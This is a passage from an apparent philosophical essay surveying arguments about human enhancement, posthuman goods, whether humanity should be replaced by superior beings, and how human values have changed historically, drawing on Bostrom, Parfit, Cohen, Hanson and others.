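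Knutzen appeals to unfinished human projects. He distinguishes activities that are worth continuing, as art may be, from those with a goal that is worth reaching. His main example of the second kind is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He compares such projects to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which early runners share in a victory they never see. He thinks finishing them would be meaningful even if it made nobody better off. Critics might compare finishing them to forming a beautiful pattern of lights that nobody will ever see. Knutzen answers that science, unlike the pattern, aims at something people have good reason to want.

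This is a reason to hope that someone carries on our work, but hardly a reason for them to stay human. Knutzen allows that minds like ours may be unable to understand all of nature, in which case only changed descendants could complete the work. They would presumably have to build on what we have done, since a machine that rediscovered physics without any connection to us would have carried out a separate project. Knutzen also accepts that his argument would no longer count against extinction if humanity ever completed all its worthwhile projects.

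### The reversal test

People might oppose changing human nature simply because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call an irrational preference for how things are "status quo bias" and cite evidence that it is common. In one study, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose what the other group had.

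Their test applies to any trait that comes in degrees. Someone who thinks more intelligence would make the world worse must also say whether less would make it better. If they think less would be worse too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be best. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because a trait can have many possible levels and only a few can be better than the levels on both sides.

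Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations:

- Evolution may have found the best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart, but scarce food and narrow birth canals once limited the size of the brain, and they matter much less now.
- Change may cost too much. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. Greater intelligence would also require adjustments, but its benefits would last.
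- The risks may be too great. But unexpected results can be good as well as bad, and cleverer people might prevent disasters that we would not see coming.
- Morality may require us to benefit only people who will exist anyway. Even so, those people could gain from becoming cleverer themselves or from having cleverer doctors.

These replies pose some difficulty for Jonas, since refusing an enhancement might also lead to an irreversible disaster. They are less of a problem for Habermas, who cares about the kind of control parents have as well as the amount. Bostrom and Ord suggest that Michael Sandel, another critic of genetic enhancement, may pass the test, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children than they do now. Fukuyama also has a partial defence, because Bostrom and Ord grant that if everyone else stays the same, making an average person either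 better or worse off creates inequality, so that person's current level can be the best one for equality.

Cohen's reply is more direct, because he never said that the present level was best. He could agree that cleverer beings would be more valuable and still want to keep us. Bostrom and Ord are looking for mistaken judgments about which outcome is better, and his preference does not depend on such a judgment. They might call the preference itself a bias, but they define the bias as an *inappropriate* preference for the status quo, and the two sides disagree about whether his is inappropriate.

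A second version of the test is harder for him to answer. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and threatens to cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people were before it came. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves in the first place, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that this enhancement would have been good too.

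Cohen could answer that a modest rise in intelligence would not replace humanity, while poisoning people would damage what he wants to keep. This is reasonable, but it commits him to accepting modest enhancements that have no other faults. His objection then applies only to very large changes. Bostrom and Ord admit that their simpler test is less decisive for such changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include the best level.

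They also imagine the poisoning being repeated. If each round left people 5 IQ points higher, the average would reach 200 on today's scale after 20 rounds, and it is hard to name a round in which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison. A conservative can still regret the total change, just as someone can regret the loss of a forest without being able to say which tree mattered, but that regret is no help in deciding when to stop.

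### Literacy, medicine and the word "human"

The same difficulty affects the word "human". Mogensen notes that it is unclear whether to count Neanderthals or *Australopithecus*, and that the future may bring harder cases, such as minds copied onto computers. He thinks the right definition depends on why someone cares about a human future. Someone who wants to conserve existing things will look for descendants who resemble us in mind and body, while someone who cares about the values guiding the future can accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons.

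Human life has already changed enormously. For most of history, most people could not read and died well before 40. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past few generations. Few conservatives want to reverse any of these changes, so they need a way to distinguish them from the changes they oppose.

Defenders of this view could say that schools and medicine have not changed our inborn potential. A baby born 20,000 years ago could probably have learned to read and lived to 80 if raised today. American life expectancy rose by 30 years in a century, but the maximum human lifespan hardly changed. The boundary between developing our potential and changing it is fairly clear, but not obviously important. If a new way of teaching let everyone remember whatever they read, most people would be delighted, and it is not clear why a drug with the same effect should be so much worse.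 Habermas can object to the intentions of whoever designs a child, but that objection does not apply when adults choose the drug for themselves.

Conservatives could instead look at how change happens. Literacy, for example, spread over centuries, so people had time to decide what to keep of the life it replaced. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think Cohen's ideas work best as limits on how change happens, which would favour changes that respect what already exists. The boundary is vague, but that does not matter much, since the boundary between a hill and a mountain is vague too. Vagueness is a bigger problem for legislators, who have to set the boundary somewhere.

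### What people would do differently

These thinkers accept some change. Habermas would let parents prevent serious diseases but not choose a child's talents. Fukuyama wants a ban on reproductive cloning, and regulators who can distinguish treatment from enhancement. Cohen held that justice always outweighs the bias towards existing things and that undeserved bad luck is unjust. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu argue that these views could commit him to enhancing people whose genes have left them worse off.

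They add that some enhancements conserve what we value. Normal ageing takes away hearing, memory and strength, so keeping these may require new technology. In another of their examples, a man takes a drug to reduce the envy that is destroying his marriage. Cohen might not want to remove envy from the whole species, but this man gives up something he already has to save something else he has that matters far more to him.

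A conservative outlook need not lead to conservative politics either. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson describes the outlook as an appreciative stance towards the given world, which Cohen shared with the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton. But McPherson thinks this stance limits which political views people can consistently hold, and that it conflicts with Cohen's own wish to correct every inequality that comes from luck.

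If no worldwide halt could last, people who hold these views would have to decide what to protect first. They could slow irreversible changes, or make sure that anyone who wanted an unaltered life could still have one. A lasting community of unaltered people might preserve much of what Cohen cherished, even if most of humanity became something else. But it would do little to reassure Fukuyama, because its members would live beside far more powerful beings who might no longer regard them as equals.

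## The view that there are goods humans cannot yet reach

Cohen and other conservatives start from goods that people already know and love. Other thinkers suspect that the best lives are beyond what humans can now experience. If they are right, descendants who stayed much like us might miss something far better than what they kept.

### Whether history will have been worth it

Parfit (2011), in *On What Matters*, asked whether the whole of history, with all its suffering, will turn out to have been worth it. He was inclined to think the past had been worth it, at least if only happiness and suffering count, because he believed there had been more happiness. But his hopes lay mainly in the future, and he expected that people would soon have greater powers to transform "not only our surroundings, but ourselves and our successors". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) quotes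 a 2015 talk in which Parfit imagined a civilisation that filled the galaxy for billions of years, with much better lives than most humans have. The third volume of *On What Matters* (Parfit 2017) adds that future humans "or supra-humans" may achieve great goods that we cannot now even imagine.

He did not think such goods would justify earlier suffering. He hoped only that they would give everyone, "including those who suffered most", reasons to be glad that the Universe exists. Later goods cannot help someone who died under torture, but people can have reason to be glad of things that do them no good, as a dying soldier may be glad that his side will win.

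Parfit wrote that our descendants *might* make the future very good, and Mogensen points out that this falls far short of saying they will. Mogensen also asks whether it would be better for humanity to continue from here, which is a different question from whether history as a whole will have been worth it. Suppose the past has a total value of −100. A future worth 40 would leave history as a whole at −60, so it would not all have been worth it, but that future would still be better than none. If the past were worth 100 and the future −40, history would have been worth it, but it would have been better to stop. People deciding what to do next can therefore ignore the value of the past.

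Parfit had a further reason to care about new kinds of good. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe a view he called Perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things in life makes a change bad, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. The best things include the finest creative work, aesthetic experience and relationships. On a view like this, one kind of experience that no human has had could matter more than any number of merely pleasant lives. But the view also counts against some transformations. If our descendants gained a new art but lost music, the change might be for the worse. Parfit called the view "crazy" in this form. It gave too little weight to ending suffering, and it could not clearly separate the best goods from the rest.

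### Better health, thought and feeling

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) tries to show that people already have reason to want such goods. He calls a being posthuman if its capacity for health, thought or feeling far exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. He claims that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, though he grants that others would be wretched, and that becoming posthuman in some way could be good for most people now alive. He leaves aside whether anyone could create such beings, what it would cost, and how it would affect society.

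The change he imagines begins modestly. Your bad knee heals, you concentrate better, and you play in a jazz band instead of watching as much television. By your 170th birthday, you enjoy music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak", and you talk with your friends in a language that can express thoughts no human today could have.

When researchers ask people how long they want to live, many say 85 or 90. Bostrom suspects they are picturing decline. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to reach 100, but 64 per cent said it would be worth reaching 100 even if they had to diet, exercise and avoid alcohol and stress. He trusts the choices of old people more. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in 12. If people at every age so far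 have mostly wanted more life, and want it even more when healthy, a healthy 150-year-old would probably want more too.

Nobody has tested this beyond the ages that people now reach, and Bostrom's comparison with paraplegia complicates it. Many able-bodied people think they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom concludes that people living a life are better judges of it than outsiders are. But the same evidence shows how well people adapt to having fewer capacities, so it gives more support to the claim that posthuman lives would be worth living than to the claim that they would be much better than ours.

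On mental ability, Bostrom observes that gifted people seem at least as eager to improve as everyone else. A fine musician still works hard to get better, whereas a millionaire gains little from another $100. Fame and money might explain this, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the gifted would still work at least as hard as the others. As in the reversal test, it would be odd if the benefits of greater ability stopped exactly at the present human maximum. The argument is sensible, but it relies on anecdote and a guess. Bostrom also admits that some people may have become gifted because they were unusually eager to improve.

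Feeling is the hardest of the three to assess, because people disagree about what a better emotional character would be. Still, almost everyone agrees that curing severe depression is an improvement, and many people work for years to become calmer or less hateful. Bostrom thinks there may also be valuable emotions that human brains cannot produce. A young child can't understand why romantic love matters so much to adults, and we may be in a similar position with these emotions. But the child can ask adults who have been in love, while we have no one to ask who has felt them.

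### A larger space of lives

Bostrom also argues from the number of possible ways of living. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and sea stretching to the horizon. The tribe has explored none of this territory, but could reasonably expect somewhere so large to hold great riches. Likewise, the ways of living open to humans are a tiny part of those open to beings with longer lives and greater minds, and it would be surprising if our part contained all the best ones.

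The vast range of possible ways of living is as good evidence that some are terrible as that some are wonderful. Suppose the worth of each were a random draw from the same bell curve. The best of 1,000 draws would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Having a thousand times as many possibilities would therefore put the best life about 50% further above the average and the worst about 50% further below it. Nobody knows the real curve, and on a different one the best life could be thousands of times better. The possibility of better lives gives people a reason to explore, but they would need some way to tell good ways of living from bad ones before adopting them.

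In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom considers why people should care about goods so unlike their own, drawing on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, roughly, something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. Posthuman goods could therefore already be among our values, even though we lack the faculties to appreciate them, in which case pursuing them would not mean giving up the values we have now. For example, someone who loves music might have reason to want a kind of music that no human ear can follow.

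This answers people who think that wanting a posthuman life must betray human values. It is less helpful for deciding which posthuman goods to pursue. A man who has fully experienced heroin may want it badly, but few people would conclude that it had been one of his values all along. Bostrom can reply that addiction stops people thinking clearly. He would then need to say which changes to a mind make its thinking clearer and which only change what it wants. The same problem arises for any attempt to judge lives we cannot imagine.

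### Whether you would still be there to benefit

A posthuman life could be wonderful without benefiting the person who set out to have it. Bostrom gives the example of Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. If a machine gradually turned Bloggs into someone just like Haydn, it would erase Bloggs's memories, aims and personality, so he would no longer exist and the better life would belong to someone else.

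Bostrom thinks people would most clearly survive becoming posthuman if the change came slowly, if they chose each step, and if it added capacities without removing old ones. They would also need to keep their memories, their friendships and many of their desires. He compares the change to growing up. An infant changes enormously in becoming an adult, and we would think it a misfortune if the child failed to develop.

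The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live 200 years or more, because memories and plans could not connect the beginning of such a life with its end. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and that better memory would preserve the link through memory. He adds that adults remember nothing of infancy, and infants make no plans for adulthood, yet it is not bad for infants to grow up. That seems right, but it shows only that a weak connection does not make a change bad for someone. Bostrom also needs to show that the person at the start has as much reason to look forward to life at 900 as to life at 50.

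Other ties could make becoming posthuman bad for a person, even if it made them healthier and wiser. For example, Mr Bloggs may have promised his life to Mrs Bloggs, who wants most of all for him to stay human. Bostrom accepts this but thinks such cases are rare, because greater capacities would help people keep most of their commitments.

He also considers the idea that each kind of creature has its own way of flourishing, so it would do a clover no good to become a rhododendron. But a clover does not care about anything, whereas people's interests depend partly on what they care about. People have reason to sleep because they are human, but that is no reason to refuse a change that would let them do without sleep. Mogensen raises a further difficulty with the example of the Eloi, the small, childlike and feeble-minded beings into which humans have evolved in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*.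 If flourishing means fulfilling the nature one happens to have, the Eloi have lost nothing worth regretting, which is hard to believe.

Like Agar's worry about the runner, these doubts apply mainly to people who already exist. Even if Glannon were right and we could not enjoy these goods ourselves, descendants born with posthuman capacities still could.

### Ending suffering, or deepening it

David Pearce has a narrower aim. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using genetic engineering and other technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. He also hopes for happiness beyond anything now known, but someone can support abolishing suffering without believing in undiscovered arts or emotions, because everyone already knows that agony is bad.

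Pain is useful because it makes people pull their hands out of fires. Pearce suggests that differences between pleasant states could guide behavior instead. Suppose our moods now range from −10 to 10. A mind that ranged from 10 to 30 would have just as many steps between its best and worst states, so a fall could still warn it that something was wrong, but no state would be bad. Bostrom thinks that minds built differently from ours might work like this. Some human evidence is encouraging. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, feels almost no pain or anxiety and has led an active life. But she has also burned herself many times without noticing, so a replacement for pain would have to warn of injury reliably.

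New capacities could also make suffering worse. A mind that can love someone for 500 years may also be able to grieve that long, and one that feels more intensely may feel agony that no human could survive. Pearce would design minds without the capacity for agony. That would protect those minds, but other designers might include that capacity by mistake or as a means of punishment.

Our descendants might create unimaginable evils as well as unimaginable goods, and *Pessimism about the Future* treats these prospects as cancelling out. But the goods are more likely than the evils if descendants mostly choose what is good for them. How likely each is depends on who holds power and what those people care about.

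The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on new kinds of suffering, is that we can reasonably believe no amount of good outweighs one hour of severe torture. A critic could imagine a series of hours, each very slightly worse than the last, from the pain of a hangnail to torture by electric shock. Somewhere in the series, a tiny rise in voltage would have to turn pain that happiness can outweigh into pain that it can't. The pessimist answers that we know some people are bald without knowing which lost hair made them so. The critic could also imagine the hour of torture spread over a long and happy life as 3,600 separate seconds. It seems absurd to prefer death to that life. The pessimist replies that we may be failing to add up the seconds, or that much of the horror of torture is dread of what comes next.

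If the pessimist is right, the future would be worse than an empty world even if Pearce's project to abolish suffering succeeded completely, because people would suffer hours of torture before then. But the essay claims only that this view is as reasonable as its rivals, and the view gives nobody a reason to oppose abolishing suffering. If people are going to go on living, those who think torture can never be outweighed have the most reason to want suffering abolished quickly.

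### Purpose when nothing needs fixing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had solved every practical problem. They would lose their jobs first, but they could also lose the need for much of what they do outside work. Few people would need to exercise if a pill kept them just as fit, or to shop if a machine predicted their tastes more accurately than they did. Machines might do much of the work of raising children better than parents. People could also remove their own boredom, so they would not need a hobby to prevent it.

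Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good, and lists five things that could make it so:

- pleasure, which could be far greater than it is now;
- the quality of experience, such as understanding something deep or beautiful;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- artificial purposes, which people take up in order to have something to strive for, as golfers decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs;
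- social and cultural ties, which can create tasks that nobody else can do for you, such as keeping a promise or honouring your own dead.

In his earlier essay, he gave a simpler answer to the worry that posthumans would find everything too easy. He said they could take on harder challenges. In a solved world, machines would already have met those challenges. Mogensen discusses a principle from the philosopher Thomas Hurka that makes this a serious loss. On this principle, the first person to climb a mountain or prove a theorem achieves the most, and each repetition is worth less, until further ones are worth nothing. So once machines had done it all, climbing and proving would have hardly any value as achievements, however much people enjoyed them.

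Most people probably don't value achievement in this way. Thousands have climbed Everest since 1953, and few seem to think it was pointless because somebody got there first. If the value lies in the effort and skill, people in a solved world could still find plenty of it through artificial purposes. But a scientist who wanted to discover something, not just work it out again, would have lost what she cared about, and an artificial purpose would be a poor substitute.

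### Replacing humanity with something better

In the cases discussed so far, the beings who enjoy the new goods are changed humans or their children. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether people should replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect if they could do so, but all humans would die as a result. They call this the Difficult Question.

A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, should accept humanity's replacement if there would be at least as many replacements and their lives would be better. On this view the deaths are a loss, but an equal gain to anyone else would offset it. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued similarly that we should arrange our own extinction if artificial beings could make better use of the planet's resources.

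Someone might try to resist by giving extra weight to people who already exist. Beard and Kaczmarek note that Parfit's late work allows this. On his view, coming into existence with a good life is a benefit, but not necessarily worth as much as an equal benefit to a person who exists anyway. Suppose each human, now or later, has 40 units of wellbeing to come and each replacement would have 60. Suppose also that the generations are equal in size and that benefits to beings who would not otherwise exist count for half.

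| Generation | Value per head if humans stay | Value per head if they are replaced | Running lead of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Next | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| The one after | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The extra weight protects the people alive at the time of the choice, but it only delays the result. Later humans would be new people too, so they would not get the extra weight and would lose the comparison in every generation.

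Special ties to humanity can give a person a different reason to refuse replacement. Parents would not exchange their child for another, even one they agreed was happier. Baum and Owe likewise report the intuition that it is unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of their families and friends. Which kinds of replacement a person would refuse depends on whom the ties are to. Someone attached only to people now alive might accept a slow replacement in which everybody lived out their life and chose to have no children, but someone attached to humanity as a continuing line would reject that too.

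Bernard Williams, in "The Human Prejudice", questioned the point of view from which anyone could call the replacements better. Some critics compare favouring humans with racism, but Williams said in his summary of the lecture (University of Oregon, *The Human Prejudice*) that they "project human attitudes onto the universe". He thought there is no cosmic standard for who matters, so our reasons have to start from human life. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who study our history and conclude that things would go better without us. Even if their reasoning were sound by their own standards, he thought, we would still have to ask whose side we were on. He also distrusted the ideal of an observer who feels everyone's suffering at once, because anyone who really felt it all and acted on it would destroy the planet.

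The obvious reply to Williams is that racists also ask people which side they are on. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends him against this charge from Savulescu, who also complains that belonging to a species is morally arbitrary. Williams's answer was that racists rarely offer race alone as their reason and usually add false claims about the people they despise, whereas "he's a human being" is a reason people give openly and understand at once. This explains why the two attitudes feel different, but it would not satisfy someone who doubts that a reason is good just because nearly everyone accepts it. Williams's question is also harder to answer about descendants than about aliens, because people might feel they were on both sides if the superior beings were our children, or minds we had made and brought up.

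If our ties to one another are morally relevant, the strangers in the Difficult Question cannot be superior in *every* relevant respect, because they lack those ties. Anyone who accepts the question as put has already agreed to leave the ties out, but whether the ties matter is most of what the total utilitarian and the loyal human disagree about.

Baum and Owe propose a compromise in which Earth and its surroundings remain for humans and other existing life, while the rest of the reachable cosmos goes to whatever is best. Even keeping the whole Milky Way for humans would take only a millionth of the total if our descendants could fill a million galaxies, as Hanson expects. The arrangement would also leave something of value if the attempt to create better beings went wrong. Baum and Owe find the case for it strong but not conclusive, since a strict utilitarian would still want that last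 millionth to go to whatever is best.

They also notice that the Difficult Question would come up again. The new beings might learn how to make something better still, and would then have to decide whether to replace themselves. A rule that always favours the superior being would leave no one secure, including beings that had replaced humanity. The new beings might therefore see the appeal of keeping a region for those who already live there. Beings better than us in every morally relevant respect would presumably also keep their promises, so under the compromise humans would be safest in the case the question describes, and much less safe beside successors who were merely more powerful.

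## How far human values have changed, and what changed them

All the views described so far depend on how easily values change. If people's deepest values have hardly changed, or have changed mainly because people heard better arguments, our descendants may keep much of what we care about, even in unfamiliar bodies. If values simply change with circumstances, radically different circumstances could give them values we would hate.

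Hanson, who is willing to accept strange descendants, thinks values have already changed a great deal. Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Mowshowitz asks Hanson which changes since ancient times people from that era would reject. Hanson answers that we no longer worship their gods, respect family lines or defer to elders. He adds that we talk back to authority, care more about romance than family devotion, and are more self-indulgent and promiscuous, and that many of them would also dislike how we command and destroy nature.

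Mowshowitz replies that most of the old attitudes were means to prosperity and social order. He thinks people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would have been content to stop if they had learned there was nothing to gain. This fits Grace's view that core values such as happiness last. Hanson doubts that people saw their own attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to anything. He adds that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, so even Grace's example of a lasting value may be fairly recent.

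Some apparent changes in values are really changes in belief. In *Narrowing Circle*, Gwern disputes the popular idea that moral concern keeps expanding, from family to nation to all humanity. People once thought gods and dead ancestors had claims on them. Modern people have dropped both from their moral concern, mostly because they think no such beings exist. Someone who would still honour the gods if they existed has kept the old value.

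Almost any value looks permanent if people describe it abstractly enough, as with Hanson's ladder from one song to something like music. A father who arranges his daughter's marriage and one who lets her choose may both want her to live well, but we can learn little from this about how later generations will live.

### Energy and tradition

Most people today think that democracy and gender equality are good and that violence and inequality of wealth are bad. For the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century, most people thought the opposite. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris attributes this reversal to changes in how societies get their energy. According to Ranalli's summary in *Fueling Value Change* (2016), tolerance of economic, political and gender hierarchy tended to rise when farming replaced foraging and to fall again with fossil fuels, while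 tolerance of violence fell throughout.

Pitetti (2017) explains in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that values change through selection. Communities that accepted hierarchy were more likely to survive as farmers, so nearly all farming communities ended up with similar values. In Morris's phrase, "each age gets the thought it needs". On this account, values can change without anyone being persuaded by an argument.

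But Morris partly agrees with Grace. He thinks evolution has given nearly everyone a concern for fairness, love, loyalty and preventing harm, and that energy affects how people interpret these values. A medieval peasant and a modern voter could both care about fairness but disagree about whether it requires equality.

Bisin (2019), in *Review Essay on Ian Morris's Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, notes that the book reads mostly like a narrative. With only three stages, it cannot easily show that energy caused values to change, because states, cities and writing were changing too. In a comment printed in the book, the classicist Richard Seaford objected that what Morris takes for a society's values may be the ideology of its rulers. Peasants left few records, so nobody can be sure how many of them thought their lords deserved their rank.

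Even if circumstances do change values, they may do so slowly. Nunn's *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior* (2022) uses a simple model to show why. In each generation, some people give up *κ* of their payoff to find out which of two actions suits present conditions, while the rest copy a random member of the previous generation. The right action adds *β* to a person's payoff and the wrong one subtracts *β*. Each generation has a chance *Δ* of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be right. The share of copiers settles at (*κ* − *Δβ*) / (*κ*(1 − *Δ*)).

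If *β* is 1, *κ* is 0.2 and the chance of a shock is 5 per cent, 79 per cent of people copy. If the chance of a shock is 15 per cent, only 29 per cent copy, and if it is above 20 per cent, copying dies out. Following tradition therefore works well in a stable world, but it makes people slow to adapt. If 80 per cent of people are copiers and conditions change once, only 20 per cent act appropriately in the first generation afterwards, 49 per cent in the third and 89 per cent in the tenth.

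Nunn points out that people rarely know what their traditions are good for. Cooks in Latin America boiled maize with limestone or ash for centuries without knowing that this prevented pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. Religious believers follow teachings because they think them true, rather than to promote social cohesion. This supports Hanson against Mowshowitz, because a value can have a practical function in history and still be an end in itself for the people who hold it. Such values can also outlast their function. Immigrants' descendants still differ in family size, trust and whether adults live with their parents, depending on where their ancestors came from. *Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano, 2026) reviews how parents, other adults and peers pass on such norms.

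However, everyone in the model wants the same payoff, so it can explain why behaviour lags behind circumstances but can't show whether people's ultimate goals have changed.

Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, look much further back. In their theory, migrations and economic upheavals left people with cultural traits that no longer suited their surroundings. Families then adapted what they taught their children, societies borrowed from one another, and selection favoured the traits that worked. It predicts that societies whose ancestors lived in very different environments will differ more in culture, and that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations will vary more internally. Data on folklore, music, pictures of common concepts, and norms and attitudes support the theory. In *Roots of Cultural Diversity*, the same economists also found less cultural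 diversity in societies whose ancestors had migrated farther from Africa.

These studies are good evidence that very old circumstances still affect culture, but weaker evidence about deep values, because they measure how much cultures vary. Two peoples can love their children in the same way and still tell quite different stories about that love.

### Changes between generations and within a life

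Surveys record what people say they care about, but they cover only a few decades. In the early 1970s the political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked West Europeans to choose their top two of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. Across six countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one, but their lead was much smaller among the young. Inglehart predicted that the balance would shift as older generations died, and by 2006 the two groups were roughly equal.

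Inglehart helped start the World Values Survey in 1981, and it has since covered more than 100 countries. In a 2000 paper, he and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that economic development tended to make people less religious and less deferential to authority. But countries with Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian histories still differed from one another, even when they were about equally rich.

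For the most part, each generation kept the priorities it had formed when young. That seems to count against the view that arguments change people's values, since adults hear arguments too. But in 2017 Inglehart and two colleagues found that attitudes to gender equality and homosexuality had begun changing much faster than one generation replaces another. They thought that pressure to conform, which had once held these changes back, was now speeding them up. People who conform are not responding to arguments either, although arguments may have persuaded the people they copied.

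None of this shows that ultimate ends changed. Choosing two goals out of four reveals a person's priorities, and someone who worries about food prices may value free speech as much as someone who doesn't worry about them. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt also argued in 1991 that the four-goal question exaggerated the trend, because it mentions inflation but not unemployment. When unemployment became the greater worry, materialists had no suitable answer.

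People may also underestimate how far their own values will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten, and compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. In one study, about 2,700 people rated values such as tradition, security and pleasure. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

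This design compares predictions with memories, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. The psychologists checked for this with personality but not with values. They compared remembered changes in personality with the change measured in a separate survey, which had followed one group of people for a decade, and found that the two were about the same size.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection. Suppose you know your values will shift by two points, but they are equally likely to become more traditional or less. Your best single guess is then no change. A prediction of no change may therefore reflect uncertainty about direction rather than an illusion. The study is still a useful warning against assuming that our present values are final, but it provides little evidence about how far a society's values can move in 1,000 years.

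### Whether the abolition of slavery was inevitable

Abolition is a good test case because slavery was once almost universal and hardly anyone now defends it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of its empire. Abolition supports the view that values improve through argument if it was bound to happen once people had thought carefully about slavery, but it supports Morris's view if industry made slavery obsolete.

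The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. Britain also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost 1.8 per cent of national income a year for 60 years. Industry could also strengthen slavery. British cotton mills increased demand for slave-grown cotton, and the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

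So ideas probably mattered, but they may have needed luck. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown observes that many Britons disapproved of slavery for decades without organising against it. He thinks the American Revolution changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way for Britons to recover their moral standing. If the American colonies had stayed in the empire, their slave owners would have been a powerful lobby against abolition.

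In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable and that a modern industrial economy with widespread slavery is quite conceivable. He cites the Netherlands, which was rich and commercially advanced but had hardly any abolitionist movement, and kept slavery in its colonies until 1863. A critic could reply that free labour would eventually have replaced slavery, or that some other crisis would have given abolitionists their chance. Later abolitions can't settle this because Britain pressed other countries to follow its example, so a hundred abolitions may amount to only one or two independent cases.

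Even if Brown is right, arguments may still have been essential. Quakers and others had developed the case against slavery long before the Revolution gave it a wide audience, and in 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade. The campaigners' best-known image showed a chained man asking whether he was not "a man and a brother". With it, they appealed to a value their audience already held and asked them to extend it, which is how Grace would expect values to change. But slave owners had heard the same appeal, and few freed anyone.

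### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson thinks arguments do little to change values, and that most people go along with the world around them. Mowshowitz says this is not true of him. In recent years Hanson has come to believe that the process that used to keep cultures functional has broken down.

He explains the theory in *Our Big Oops*. People succeed by copying one another, and selection then preserves the habits that help a group survive. This still works well for things people can vary on their own, such as tools or business methods. It works badly for shared norms, such as the age at which everyone expects to marry, because no one can change them alone. Such norms improve only if there are many separate cultures and the badly adapted ones die out or copy their neighbours.

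| | About 300 years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | One dominant culture among the world's elites |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and plague | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates do most of the selecting |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
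| Change from within | Peasants resisted new customs | People admire activists who campaign for new customs |

Hanson expects less variety, weaker selection and faster change to make norms drift away from whatever helps a culture last. Some of this drift is random, and some is a return to forager habits, such as more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion and work, which farming societies had suppressed. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he also blames schools for putting young elites together in youth cultures that have quickly changed core values.

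The clearest symptom, in his view, is falling fertility, because healthy species do not decline in times of peace and plenty. He expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop. Meanwhile, small, inward-looking religious groups with large families would keep growing. His examples are the Amish, Christian communities that restrict modern technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. Both have been doubling about every 20 years. If they number 2.5 million together, eleven more doublings, which would take 220 years, would bring them to about 5 billion.

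If that happened, our descendants would worship God, honour their elders and put family before romance. This would reverse many of the losses on Hanson's list without anyone being persuaded. He does not expect it to last, because the new majority would become rich and peaceful, and their values would start to drift too.

### Objections to the theory

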